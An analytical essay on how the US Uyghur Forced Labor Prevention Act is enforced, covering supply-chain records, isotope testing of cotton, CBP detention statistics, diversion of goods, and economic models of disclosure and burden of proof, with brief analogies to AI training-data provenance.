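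Suppliers often have a legitimate reason to redact records, such as hiding their prices from competitors. However, an official needs the amount and the names of both parties to match an invoice to a bank transfer. If the supplier has redacted these details, the official may be unable to match the two documents even when both are genuine.

CBP seems to have become stricter about translation. The 2022 strategy presented English documents as a way to make review more efficient, whereas the newer guidance treats untranslated ones as a likely reason for failure and recommends a searchable, indexed file without duplicates. An importer with 30 days to answer a detention notice may have to gather these documents from companies in several countries, including some companies it has never dealt with directly. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a case study from the guidance in which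 an importer that spots a possible link to Xinjiang holds a mock detention to find out how quickly it can gather the documents.

Missing records from a single supplier can undermine a whole exception request, according to McAllister and colleagues. TexData goes further, stating that one undocumented tier is enough for CBP to refuse entry. If the dye house provides no records, the importer cannot show that the cloth it received from the dye house was the cloth the weaving mill sent. The Brazilian bale numbers and Chinese production logs may be accurate, but they may describe cotton that went into a different company's shirts.

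Even a complete set of records is useless if nobody can connect it to the shipment. CBP rejected production records for this reason in a case about imported nails, which did not concern forced labour. The forms did not name the manufacturer, and the only signature on them was "Lee". Their purchase order numbers did not match the one on the invoice, packing list and bill of lading. The importer also submitted photographs, supposedly of the factory's front gate and machinery, but nothing in them identified the company.

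If a new shipment has exactly the same supply chain as one CBP has already released, the importer can point this out and ask for a faster decision.

### Checking the quantities

Officials can also check whether the quantities in a file are physically possible. Suppose the spinning mill documents purchases of 100 tonnes of Brazilian cotton. Spinning removes dirt, seed fragments and short fibres, so this mill turns only 85% of the cotton's weight into yarn. It should have 85 tonnes of Brazilian yarn to sell, but its invoices show 120 tonnes sold as Brazilian.

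- Yarn the documents support: 100 × 0.85 = 85 tonnes.
- Yarn with no documented source: 120 − 85 = 35 tonnes.
- Raw cotton needed to spin those 35 tonnes: 35 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 41 tonnes.

Even if the mill's machines wasted no cotton, 100 tonnes of cotton could not make 120 tonnes of pure cotton yarn, and 20 tonnes would remain unexplained. More plausible innocent explanations are that the mill may have had Brazilian yarn in stock from the previous year, bought some from another spinner, or blended in polyester. Each of these should have left records, such as a stock count or an invoice for the polyester.

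A single importer's file may not show the discrepancy. If the mill sold 60 tonnes of yarn to each of two customers and gave both the same papers for the 100 tonnes of cotton, each customer could show more than enough cotton for its yarn. Someone would have to see the mill's total sales to discover that it had used the same papers twice. Mills are reluctant to share those totals because they reveal how much other customers buy.

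A mismatch in quantities is stronger evidence against a claim of origin than a match is for it. A mill might buy 100 tonnes of cotton from Brazil and 100 from Xinjiang, then sell 85 tonnes of yarn labelled with each origin. Its accounts would balance even if workers had put Xinjiang cotton into the "Brazilian" yarn. Only physical separation, with a record of the bales used for each lot, can rule that out.

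The Department of Homeland Security applies the same reasoning to labour. In an exception review, evidence may include the number of workers in each job, their hours, the material they used and their daily output. If a factory's listed workers could not have produced everything it sold, other people must have done some of the work. The department also suggests that importers investigate further when a country appears to supply more of a material than it can produce, since some of it may have come from elsewhere.

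### What isotopes show about cotton

A laboratory can test the cotton itself. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses. Most oxygen atoms, for example, are oxygen-16, but a small share are the heavier oxygen-18. Laboratories measure the ratio *R* of heavy to light atoms and compare it with an international standard:

δ = *R*(sample) / *R*(standard) − 1

They usually give the result in parts per thousand (‰). The standard for oxygen is ocean water, so cotton with a value of 30‰ has an oxygen-18 ratio 3% higher than ocean water's.

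Eckmann and Beussman explain in *Differentiation of Cotton Fabrics Using Stable Isotope Ratio Mass Spectrometry* (2026) why isotope ratios in cotton vary with geography. As moisture in the air condenses and falls as rain, the balance of heavy and light atoms in the remaining vapour changes, so the balance in rain differs from place to place. Cotton plants build their fibres partly from that water, after evaporation from the soil and leaves has changed the ratios again. The carbon ratio depends on how the plant takes in and processes carbon dioxide. Together, these ratios reflect the conditions in which the cotton grew.

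A laboratory needs reference samples to match an isotopic profile to a place. *3 Key Insights from CBP’s New Isotopic Testing Guidance for UFLPA Compliance*, by Oritain, a company that sells such tests, quotes CBP's advice that the samples should have a known origin and cover every commercially important growing region for the crop. To rule out Xinjiang, a laboratory therefore needs authentic cotton from Xinjiang, where access is restricted. It also needs to keep collecting samples, because water supplies and weather change the isotope ratios over time.

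Published error rates give less reason to trust origin testing than the chemistry does. In *Tracing the origin of cotton* (2021), Ziegler, Costa and colleagues measured hydrogen and carbon isotopes, along with strontium, manganese and zinc, in 55 samples of raw, undyed cotton from 11 countries. They trained a simple classifier on 40 samples and tested it on 10 others, repeating this with ten random divisions of the data. On average, the classifier assigned 72% of samples to the right country. It was right for every sample from Uzbekistan, but for only 66% of those from China, 61% from the United States and 44% from Turkey.

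If those rates held at a port, the test would miss about a third of Chinese cotton. But the study probably included only about six Chinese samples, so that figure is very uncertain, and the test could well do better with a larger reference collection. Ziegler and colleagues also give only the share of each country's cotton that the classifier recognised. They don't report how often it mistook Brazilian cotton for Chinese, which would matter to importers because that error would get legitimate shirts detained. The test identified the cotton's country, not whether it grew in Xinjiang, though most Chinese cotton does.

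Eckmann and Beussman tested finished goods, including undershirts, towels and gauze. They could tell all eight products apart by at least one isotope, but could not tell apart three shirts from the same packet. They did not try to identify where the cotton grew. Their results also show that a laboratory could easily sample the wrong part of a garment. Sewing thread differed sharply from the cloth of the same shirt, perhaps because the thread was partly synthetic, and one shirt's back panel differed from its front and sleeves.

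Mixing creates a more serious problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that Brazilian cotton has an oxygen value of 26‰ and Xinjiang cotton 34‰. An even blend would measure about 30‰, which might be normal for cotton from some third country. If only 5% of the blend were Xinjiang cotton, it would measure 0.4‰ more than pure Brazilian cotton. That is less than the typical variation of 0.6 or 0.7‰ that Eckmann and Beussman found within two of their undershirts. Yet the law sets no minimum share of Xinjiang cotton, so even a blend that a laboratory cannot detect triggers the presumption.

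Processing may also distort the result. Eckmann and Beussman leave dyes, other treatments and polyester blends for future research. In *Dyeing Behavior of Blended Yarns Based on Stable Isotope Technology*, Shen, Cai and colleagues found that reactive dyes changed the hydrogen and oxygen ratios of viscose, a fibre made from plant cellulose, but left its carbon ratio almost unaffected. Cotton is also cellulose, so dyes could plausibly have a similar effect on it. The method does not work for polysilicon because it is not grown.

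CBP therefore gives the tests a limited role. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importer Due Diligence Should Include Isotopic Testing, CBP Says* reports that CBP is expanding its testing at three laboratories but cannot test every import. The agency encourages importers to commission their own tests and warns them not to rely on isotopes alone. The 2022 strategy allows a test to replace part of the paper trail if the importer shows that the test is reliable, applies it to the right stage of the supply chain and connects the result to the specific shipment. Isotopes are probably most useful for contradicting a claim. If the shirts' profile matches no known Brazilian cotton, CBP has a reason to doubt the papers, even if the laboratory cannot tell where the cotton grew.

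DNA tests are still less practical for cotton. The review *Research progress in geographic origin traceability technology for cotton fibers* (Wang, Jiang, Bao and Liu, 2024) describes DNA analysis as highly accurate in principle, but reports that complete DNA is hard to extract from mature fibres and that no complete genetic database exists for comparison. DNA also identifies a variety of cotton more directly than a place, so two regions that plant the same seed may be difficult to tell apart.

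### Why audits in Xinjiang carry little weight

Laboratory tests cannot show whether cotton pickers were forced to work. Companies usually investigate working conditions by sending auditors to the factory. The Department of Homeland Security expects a credible auditor to arrive unannounced, see the dormitories and canteens as well as the workshop, and interview workers in their own language without intimidation. The auditor should also examine how the factory recruited its workers, because coercion often happens before they arrive.

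The department doubts that auditors can do this in Xinjiang. The authorities restrict access, and workers under surveillance cannot safely describe their conditions. Forced and voluntary workers may work in the same factory, and officials and businesses have reasons to hide the difference. The department therefore warns that audits in the region may not be credible. It does not accept an audit alone as sufficient due diligence anywhere. It sees similar obstacles at factories elsewhere in China that employ minority workers transferred from Xinjiang. *China thwarts accurate audits of Xinjiang supply chains, US lawmakers hear* (Patrick, 2024) quotes Thea Lee, then a senior Labor Department official, who called due diligence in Xinjiang "impossible" under the conditions the Chinese government has set.

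Importers must meet the same standard despite these obstacles. The evidence in an exception review may include a full list of the workers who made the goods, whether each worker comes from Xinjiang, and how and to whom the factory paid their wages. For each worker from Xinjiang, the importer should be able to show that recruitment, travel and continued employment were voluntary, and that nobody had threatened to detain the worker's relatives. A factory in Xinjiang that treated everyone well would have great difficulty proving it, so for such a factory the presumption works much like a ban, even though the law allows it to be rebutted.

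Companies seeking an exception may still need the codes of conduct, training and supplier audits in the government's guidance. Steptoe points out that these systems matter less in ordinary cases.

### Records that are hard to invent

CBP prefers documents that companies produced in the ordinary course of business. For the shirts, the Brazilian gin numbered its bales, and the mill's bank paid for them, months before CBP detained anything, so nobody yet had a reason to tailor the records to this shipment. A mill that regularly supplies the American market could still falsify its records in advance, because it knows that customs officers may eventually ask for them. Even so, a certificate written the week after a detention notice deserves more suspicion than a bale list from the previous harvest.

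Who holds the records also matters. Wang, Jiang, Bao and Liu observe that cotton import documents are easy to forge. It is much easier for one company to invent a certificate of origin than a purchase that also appears in the seller's accounts, a bank's records and a carrier's bill of lading, because those records would all have to match on the date, quantity and parties.

The spinning mill's production log is the most vulnerable part of the file. It is the only record of which bales became which yarn, and the mill writes it without any outsider present, much as an AI developer writes its own training logs. Officials can still check the log against the records of the mill's suppliers and customers. The bales should match those the cotton merchant delivered, and the yarn should match what the weaving mill received in lot number and weight. To hide the 35 extra tonnes, the mill would have to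 change its own log and persuade its suppliers or customers to change their records.

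## Has the presumption kept forced-labour goods out?

The presumption has kept some forced-labour goods out of the United States. CBP has refused thousands of shipments under the UFLPA, and companies in several industries have changed suppliers for the goods they sell there. But some forced-labour goods now go to other countries instead, and there is little evidence that the law has freed workers in Xinjiang. Nobody knows how much Xinjiang material still enters the United States, because customs officers can count only what they stop.

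### What CBP counts

CBP publishes its figures by fiscal year (October to September) on an online dashboard. Published totals for fiscal 2025 include 7,325, 11,382 and 22,398 shipments. These totals count different things, so all three are probably correct.

Until January 2026, CBP counted everything in one customs entry as one shipment. CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* announced that the agency would count each import transaction separately. An order of cotton shirts, dresses and trousers that used to be one shipment now counts as three (Santos, Rock and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws*). CBP also redefined "stopped" to cover any shipment that its systems flag as a possible violation and hold back from release, even if no officer detains it and the importer never hears about it. By the new count, CBP stopped 22,398 shipments in fiscal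 2025 and apparently detained about half of them.

| Fiscal year | Stopped, old count | Detained, new count | Value detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from 21 June) | about 1,500 | 2,335 | $471 million |
| 2023 | about 4,000 | 10,855 | $1,420 million |
| 2024 | about 4,600 | 11,307 | $1,762 million |
| 2025 | 7,325 | 11,382 | $167 million |
| 2026 (part of the year) | discontinued | 5,650 | $112 million |

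The last two columns come from LaScaleia's investor note, *Plenty of Downside for Investors from a Trade Tool Trump Hasn't Used*. The old count's 2025 figure comes from Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026). Its 2023 and 2024 figures are monthly averages from a letter by DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025), multiplied by twelve. Subtracting those two figures from the three-year total of 10,142 in Mondaq's *New Sectors Designated as High Priority Enforcement Under UFLPA* gives the 2022 figure.

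Some published comparisons mix the two counts. Santos and colleagues compare 7,423 stopped shipments in 2025 with 11,816 in 2024, but the 2024 figure is almost certainly from the new count. Their comparison suggests a fall of more than a third, whereas the old count rose by about 60%. CBP may have made a similar mistake. A spokesperson gave monthly averages of 944 and 954 for the two years, and The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved the Uyghur Forced Labor Law* reported that these used the old methodology. However, they come to about 11,300 and 11,400 a year, which matches the new count.

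The value of the goods CBP stopped, which doesn't depend on how it counts shipments, fell by about 90% between 2024 and 2025. Most of the drop was in solar equipment. Groom reported for Reuters in February 2026 that the customs category containing solar panels and cells made up 82% of the $3.94 billion in goods stopped since 2022. CBP later released more than 79% of those solar-type goods, by value.

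The value of the goods CBP refused therefore fell by about 60% rather than 90%, from about $236 million in 2024 to about $95 million in 2025, according to Santos and colleagues. CBP had been stopping expensive shipments and releasing most of them. In 2025 it stopped more of the cheaper ones, including thousands of shipments of clothing and drones, and refused most of what it stopped.

### The drop in mid-2025

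Monthly stops also rose and then fell sharply within fiscal 2025, which the annual figures don't show. CBP stopped 1,319 shipments in December 2024 and 1,945 in January 2025, both on the old count, as companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs. From April to August 2025 it stopped an average of 224 a month. Before the rush, from January 2023 to September 2024, the average was 365 a month, according to The Capitol Forum's *Trump's U.S. Customs and Border Protection Has Dramatically Reduced Policing* (2025).

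The dashboard at first showed 14 stopped shipments for July 2025. After The Capitol Forum asked about the figure, CBP changed it to 184 without explaining why. The agency defended its record by pointing to an average of 565 detentions a month so far that fiscal year, up from 383 the year before. That average included the winter rush, so it was compatible with the slump.

Customs officers may have had less time to police forced labour because they were enforcing President Trump's new tariffs, as several people told The Capitol Forum. LaScaleia thinks the administration also wanted stable trade relations with China. Michael Littenberg, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, offered The Wire China a more favourable explanation, that companies were importing fewer goods made with forced labour.

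Better compliance could explain a gradual decline, but it fits poorly with a sudden one in the month the tariffs arrived. A drop in trade doesn't seem to explain it either. Imports from China fell, but The Capitol Forum found that combined imports from China and five countries where CBP often finds goods with links to Xinjiang (Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, India and Mexico) held level. The tariff explanation seems more likely, though none of these figures shows how officers spent their time.

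Members of Congress have asked for that information twice. In December 2025 a group of House Democrats asked how many staff CBP had moved to other duties. On 3 September 2026 eight members from both parties asked for a briefing within 30 days, in a letter published by Rep. Chris Smith's office (2026). They asked how staffing had changed since 2024, how many shipments were released and refused in each sector, and what evidence CBP requires from importers. They welcomed the summer's additions to the Entity List, but understood that hundreds more proposed listings were awaiting approval.

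### Releases, exceptions and small importers

From fiscal 2022 to 2024, CBP released about 53% of the shipments it stopped. In fiscal 2025, under the old counting method, it released about 6.5% and refused about 83%.

Probably only a tiny share of the released shipments involved a successful rebuttal of the presumption, because the evidence for one is so hard to collect. Most were probably released after an applicability review, in which the importer shows that the presumption does not cover its goods, rather than an exception review, in which the importer rebuts the presumption. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the dashboard puts both kinds of release in the same total, so it gives no number for exceptions, although CBP has to report each one to Congress.

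A refusal also does not show that CBP found forced labour. Santos and colleagues suggest that some importers exported or abandoned their goods because a review was too much work for a low-value shipment. On the old count, the average stopped shipment in 2025 was worth $25,793. If collecting and translating tracing records cost $10,000 (an invented figure), that would be 39% of the value of that shipment but only 1% of a million-dollar cargo of solar panels. A small company also buys too little yarn to persuade a spinning mill to share its production logs. Littenberg was talking about larger companies when he said that companies had improved.

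One reply is that any exemption for small shipments would be easy to abuse. Until 2025, packages worth less than $800 could enter the United States with few reporting requirements, and The Capitol Forum reports that importers used this exemption to import goods made with forced labour. A large company could split its orders to qualify. It would be safer to make it cheaper for importers to prove that their goods were not made with forced labour. CBP has begun working with technology companies on digital "product passports", which let an importer check its supply chain with the agency before the goods arrive. Santos and colleagues understand that only certain ports accept the passports so far.

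### Changes in sourcing

*Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judges the law's first three years favourably. It argues that critics expect too much, since nobody thinks laws against murder have failed because some murderers escape. That is fair, but police know roughly how many murders there are, and nobody has a comparable figure for Xinjiang goods. CSIS has better evidence on how companies responded.

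A RAND study summarised by CSIS found that direct imports from Xinjiang fell steeply between the law's signing in December 2021 and early 2023. Imports from China of goods at risk of being made with forced labour fell only slightly, and American companies still had considerable exposure to Xinjiang-linked firms two to four tiers down their supply chains. The small fall is the more informative result, because a company can stop buying directly from Xinjiang without changing where its supplier in eastern China gets its cotton.

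Sheng Lu, a professor at the University of Delaware, studied trade in cotton clothing over two years under the law. American imports fell from both China and the countries that process Chinese materials, while American exports of raw cotton to China, Vietnam and Bangladesh rose. This is what one would expect if factories were replacing Xinjiang cotton with American cotton for their American orders.

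As CSIS describes them, both studies track trade over time and cannot separate the UFLPA's effects from those of other events in the period. The United States already had tariffs on Chinese goods. CBP had also issued a withhold release order against Xinjiang cotton before Congress passed the UFLPA, and CSIS notes that many brands left Xinjiang suppliers in response.

The timing is more convincing for vinyl flooring, which contains the plastic PVC. CBP began detaining flooring in March 2023, more than a year before the government made PVC a priority sector. Imports of vinyl flooring fell 48% year on year, and industry executives said American companies had moved away from Xinjiang suppliers. In 2022, researchers linked a German carmaker to a Chinese parts supplier, but the carmaker reported the parts to CBP only after the government added the supplier to the Entity List in December 2023. CSIS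 concludes that companies respond more to detentions and listings than to the law itself or to academic research. If so, the 2025 slump could have affected far more goods than the shipments CBP failed to stop.

The BBC used isotopic tests to find out where the tomatoes in supermarket tomato paste had grown. Some pastes sold as Italian in Britain and the European Union contained Chinese tomatoes, but none of those it tested in the United States did. Because the BBC compared markets under different rules, a global cause such as a change in the world price of tomatoes is a less likely explanation. But this was a spot check, with no American samples from before the UFLPA. CBP had also restricted Xinjiang tomatoes under section 307 before that law, so the result is evidence for import bans generally rather than for the presumption in particular.

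### Separate production lines

The solar industry shows how an American buyer can get a product free of Xinjiang inputs while Xinjiang keeps producing. According to Bernreuter Research, a market research firm, Xinjiang's share of global capacity to make solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41% in 2021 to 24.8% in 2025. Two of the three main producers outside China had deliberately moved their sourcing away from Xinjiang by 2023, and by mid-2025 all three very likely bought no raw materials from China.

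The producers' decisions are easier to attribute to American pressure than the fall in Xinjiang's share is. A region's share can shrink without any of its plants closing. If world capacity had doubled from 100 units to 200, Xinjiang's capacity could have grown from 41 units to nearly 50 while its share fell from 41% to 24.8%. American subsidies for solar manufacturing, which the Trump administration has since decided to end, also encouraged companies to build elsewhere.

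Xinjiang's share of China's metallurgical-grade silicon, which chemical plants purify into polysilicon, has meanwhile risen to 53%. Polysilicon made in other Chinese provinces may therefore contain silicon from Xinjiang, in which case the presumption still applies.

Bernreuter also found that the largest Chinese panel makers have set up separate production lines that use non-Chinese polysilicon for exports to the United States. This complies with the UFLPA, which applies to the imported goods and not to everything their maker sells, unless the maker is on the Entity List. The same company can use Xinjiang polysilicon in panels for other countries. In the extreme case, manufacturers would send all their clean material to the United States and all their Xinjiang material elsewhere, and forced-labour production would not fall at all. CSIS recommends trade restrictions against such separation.

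Importers can also divert goods by re-exporting them after CBP stops them. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45% of companies that had a shipment stopped said they had re-exported it. Cargo flights from Xinjiang to Europe have also increased. In *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, Reisboard counts 29 flights in one year from Urumqi, the region's capital, to Liège in Belgium. These flights show that goods from Xinjiang can be sold in Europe, but not that the cargo would otherwise have gone to the United States.

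### Hidden origins

Other goods may still reach the United States with their origin disguised. In May 2026 Oritain reported that exposure to prohibited cotton among 40 companies it surveyed had returned to its pre-UFLPA level. Oritain sells origin tests, so it benefits if importers distrust their suppliers' documents. The 40 companies may not be typical, and published error rates for cotton tests are high enough to justify some caution.

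The result is still plausible, because Lu's data cover a period before the drop in stopped shipments in 2025. Laura Murphy, who had worked on the UFLPA at the Department of Homeland Security, told The Capitol Forum that year that companies were moving resources from human rights compliance to tariffs. Companies may have improved their sourcing at first and relapsed when they thought enforcement had weakened.

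Reisboard instead attributes Oritain's finding to Chinese digital trade platforms, which he says conceal the origin of goods. One of his arguments is that the Chinese company Alibaba has major logistics facilities or trade-platform partnerships in ten countries, and seven of them have each had more than $1 million of goods detained under the UFLPA. This is weak evidence of transshipment (routing goods through a third country, sometimes to hide their origin), because Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand have large export industries of their own. Reisboard concedes that the overlap may be incidental.

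Reisboard's point about Chinese law is stronger. Rules issued in March 2025 let China's government restrict the transfer of data to organisations involved in foreign sanctions, and rules issued in April 2026 restrict gathering information about supply chains. Reisboard warns that China could name CBP officials or offices under the March 2025 rules, and that Chinese suppliers could then not cooperate with inquiries about sourcing.

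The presumption would partly protect the United States against such secrecy. If a Chinese mill is barred from sharing its production logs, the American importer fails the applicability review, and the mill may lose a customer. But CBP needs information to suspect the goods. It may never suspect a shirt with convincing false papers from a third country, in which case the importer would not have to prove anything.

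### Import bans under tariff pressure

Diversion would be harder if other countries refused the same goods. Canada and Mexico have adopted bans on forced-labour imports, and the European Union's ban is due to follow. The United States has begun pressing other governments to adopt similar bans through tariffs and labour commitments in trade deals.

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative to impose tariffs on countries whose practices it judges unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. On 2 June 2026, the Trade Representative ruled against all 60 economies it had investigated over forced-labour imports. According to Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026), it found that 54 had failed to impose and effectively enforce a ban, and that the other six had bans but did not enforce them effectively. It proposed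 extra tariffs of roughly 10% to 12.5%, with exceptions and lower rates for some clothing and textiles. The law firm Thompson Hine reports that the final action came on 23 July. Several governments objected, and the International Economic Law and Policy Blog has discussed ways to challenge the tariffs in court.

A tariff on a whole country gives an individual factory no reason to trace its cotton, because the factory pays the same rate whatever the records show. The tariff can reduce forced labour only if it leads a government to adopt and enforce a ban. The six economies with ineffective bans show that adopting a ban is easier than enforcing it. Customs officers also have to collect the tariffs, and in 2025 that work seems to have reduced enforcement of the UFLPA.

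### Workers in Xinjiang

The evidence is weakest on the law's most ambitious purpose, ending forced labour in the region. Researchers cannot interview Uyghur workers freely. Chinese government reports suggest that state agencies carried out more than three million labour transfers in 2023, significantly more than the year before. CSIS sees some risk that the UFLPA encouraged the Chinese government to expand the transfer programmes.

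CSIS also lists improvements, including hundreds of thousands fewer people in detention and fewer checkpoints, and thinks the law probably contributed to them. But other countries were also pressing China at the time, and some of the changes may be part of a longer-term Chinese strategy. CSIS advises "extreme skepticism" towards any definitive claim about how the law has affected Uyghurs.

There is more evidence that American measures have hurt businesses. In March 2025 Ma Xingrui, then the Communist Party's secretary in Xinjiang, called sanctions one of the biggest challenges to the region's development. One listed company told a court it had lost its only American customer. A few companies in China have said they now refuse to recruit through the government's labour schemes, presumably to keep foreign buyers.

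Financial losses need not change government policy, however. A study published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research examined earlier American sanctions on the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, the state-run paramilitary conglomerate. Stock returns at firms the Corps controlled fell by 1.15 percentage points relative to a portfolio of unrelated companies, a loss of about $129 million in market value. Because it has a comparison group, the study tests cause better than the trade studies do, although it covers sanctions rather than the UFLPA. After the sanctions, the Corps received cheaper loans, lower taxes and larger subsidies, so the Chinese state absorbed some of the cost.

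Xinjiang's textile industry, which depends on exports, has also expanded significantly, according to the lawmakers' September 2026 letter. The UFLPA has been in force for a little over four years, and CSIS points out that dismantling a state forced-labour system, as Uzbekistan appears to have done, can take a decade or more and usually has several causes.

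## When does shifting the burden of proof work?

Under the UFLPA, CBP can refuse a shipment without proving forced labour. Such a rule does more good than harm only if innocent companies can usually clear their goods and guilty ones usually can't. In the early 1980s, economists began to work out when a company's failure to prove something is good evidence against it.

### Why silence can be bad news

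In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a man selling boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and the buyers know that he knows. He may say nothing or be vague, but he may not lie, and anyone can count the apples afterwards for free.

Suppose an apple is worth a dollar, every number of apples is equally likely, and buyers start by offering $50 for an unlabelled box.

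- Sellers with more than 50 apples label their boxes, because the label earns them more than $50.
- Buyers realise that the unlabelled boxes now hold 50 apples at most, and cut their offer to $25.
- Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then label theirs, and the offer falls to about $12.50.
- This continues until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to label it.

Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman derived the end result in one step. If the box held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three", so a seller who says nothing must have none. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers can work this out from the seller's motives without any experience of him, and the result holds even for a monopolist who will never see them again.

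*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal data about his product but cannot misreport it. The buyer does best to adopt what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. The UFLPA requires customs officers to be this sceptical about goods linked to Xinjiang.

Ordinary customers may be less suspicious. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that as AI companies gain users, they profit more from seeming trustworthy than from giving users something to check. The paper is about the answers AI systems give, not where the systems came from. But if customers are equally trusting about provenance, developers will not document it without legal pressure.

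### Why honest sellers stay silent too

Now suppose that a seller must pay $10 to have his apples certified. A seller with five apples would lose money by proving it. The market settles where sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent and buyers pay $10 for an unlabelled box, because those boxes hold 10 apples on average. (A seller with exactly 20 is indifferent, since $20 minus the fee is also $10.) Buyers can no longer infer from a seller's silence that he is among the worst. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on a well-known model of disclosure costs, Zhu likewise says that a silent company may be hiding good news as well as bad from investors.

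*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling can still happen when sellers must pay to disclose, unless some sellers would be worse off disclosing than letting buyers assume the worst. In the apple market, sellers with fewer than ten apples are in that position.

Other sellers say nothing because they have nothing to show. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes models in which sellers with bad news stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from sellers with no information. If half the apple sellers have never counted their apples, and certification is free again, then those who know they have fewer than about 41 stay silent, and buyers pay about $41 for an unlabelled box. The uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average, so their sellers lose about $9 a box because buyers can't distinguish them from the sellers concealing low counts. An honest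 spinning mill that never recorded its bale numbers has the same problem with CBP.

Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can check the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." He found that when a buyer can take in only a few items out of many, the salesman picks the most favourable ones. An official with a thousand-page file is in a similar position, unless she knows which documents to ask for.

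Forgery undermines disclosure more than the cost of disclosing does. If anyone can print a convincing label reading "100 apples", the label is worthless. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, Jovanovic (1982) concluded that markets produce too much disclosure and that governments should not require more, but warned that this conclusion seemed to depend on assuming that sellers cannot misrepresent their goods.

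In practice, makers can usually forge proof if they spend enough. Suppose an honest file costs $2,000 to assemble, a convincing fake costs $10,000, and access to the market is worth $6,000. Innocent makers will submit files and guilty ones won't. If access is worth $50,000, both will submit files, and the examiner learns nothing from receiving one. If access is worth $1,000, neither will submit a file. So the more access is worth, the more expensive the proof has to be to forge.

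Outside auditors may misreport when the companies they audit choose and pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. When the researchers changed the market for some plants to give auditors a reason to be accurate, the auditors reported more truthfully, and those plants then cut their pollution. The effectiveness of a presumption that accepts auditors' certificates therefore depends heavily on who pays the auditors.

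Grossman suggested warranties for cases where direct proof is too expensive. A carmaker that cannot cheaply prove a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down. A developer could similarly promise to pay if a pirated book turned up in its training data. But a car's owner will notice a breakdown, whereas nobody may ever find the book. If nobody does, the warranty costs a dishonest developer nothing.

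### Who should carry the burden?

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way to save money on evidence. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, it settles the question, and either side can afford to present it. Only the party with the burden ever does so, and only when the evidence is favourable. An accuser with the burden therefore pays for proof when the accusation is true, and an accused party with the burden pays when it is false. It is cheaper to put the burden on the accuser if:

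probability the accusation is true × accuser's cost of proof < probability it is false × accused's cost of proof

This would explain why plaintiffs usually carry the burden, since most people obey the law most of the time. Hay and Spier give an example in which 90% of people comply and proof costs the plaintiff 50% more than it costs the defendant. The plaintiff should still carry the burden unless the known facts are at least six times as likely after a violation as after lawful behaviour. A surgical instrument left inside a patient might pass that test, but a failed operation alone would not. Courts also shift the burden when one side has much better access to the evidence. For example, taxpayers generally have to prove their own finances in the US Tax Court.

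Who bears the burden of proof also affects what a court can infer from silence. Suppose a driver is sued over an accident, and both sides have the same undisputed videotape of it. If everyone expects the driver to lose when nobody plays the tape, a careful driver will play it, so one who doesn't was probably careless. If everyone expects the plaintiff to lose in that case, the driver's silence isn't evidence of anything. Hay and Spier point out that this holds whatever the standard of proof. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) studies courts with imperfect evidence that the parties can distort, and also finds that fixing the burden can help coordinate the parties' expectations.

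Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, disagrees with this focus on the cost of evidence. He asks how the prospect of litigation affects people's behaviour, and finds that the incentive to behave well is strongest when the burden lies on the party whose behaviour is not in question. His result applies only indirectly to an importer, who has to answer for a farm that somebody else runs. It applies much more directly to a developer answering for its own training run, where it would leave the burden with the accuser.

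### Five conditions

These arguments suggest that a presumption needs to meet five conditions.

- The trigger predicts the forbidden origin. Otherwise most of the people who have to prove their innocence are innocent, and their costs buy very little.
- An innocent party can afford the proof. This includes having the records, because no budget will recreate a log that nobody kept.
- A guilty party cannot easily forge the proof, given what the product is worth.
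- Officials can refuse the product at a checkpoint where refusal matters. The apple seller labels his box because silence lowers his price. A company that can sell the same goods through another door, or in another country, has less reason to prove anything.
- Somebody reviews errors.

Shavell (1995) makes the case for review in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. The losing party often knows whether the decision was wrong. If mostly wronged parties appeal, a second tribunal can correct many mistakes while hearing only a fraction of the cases, which may be cheaper than making every first decision more careful. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, adds that the threat of an appeal can improve first decisions even when nobody brings one. An appeal helps a maker whose good records an examiner misread, but a maker with no records will lose again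 for the same reason.

### A thousand products

An invented example illustrates how much the trigger matters. Of 1,000 products, 50 have the forbidden origin and the other 950 do not. If makers have to prove a clean origin, 70% of innocent makers can satisfy the examiner, and so can 10% of guilty ones, through forged records or luck.

Suppose the law presumes that all 1,000 products are tainted. It then excludes 30% of the 950 innocent products, or 285, and 90% of the 50 tainted ones, or 45. Guilty makers are three times as likely to fail the examination, but there are so many more innocent makers that about 86% of the excluded products are innocent.

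Now suppose the presumption applies only after a trigger, such as a listed supplier, that flags 90% of tainted products and 5% of innocent ones. On average, it flags 45 tainted products and 47.5 innocent ones. The examiner then excludes 90% of the flagged tainted products and 30% of the flagged innocent ones, or about 40 tainted and 14 innocent products.

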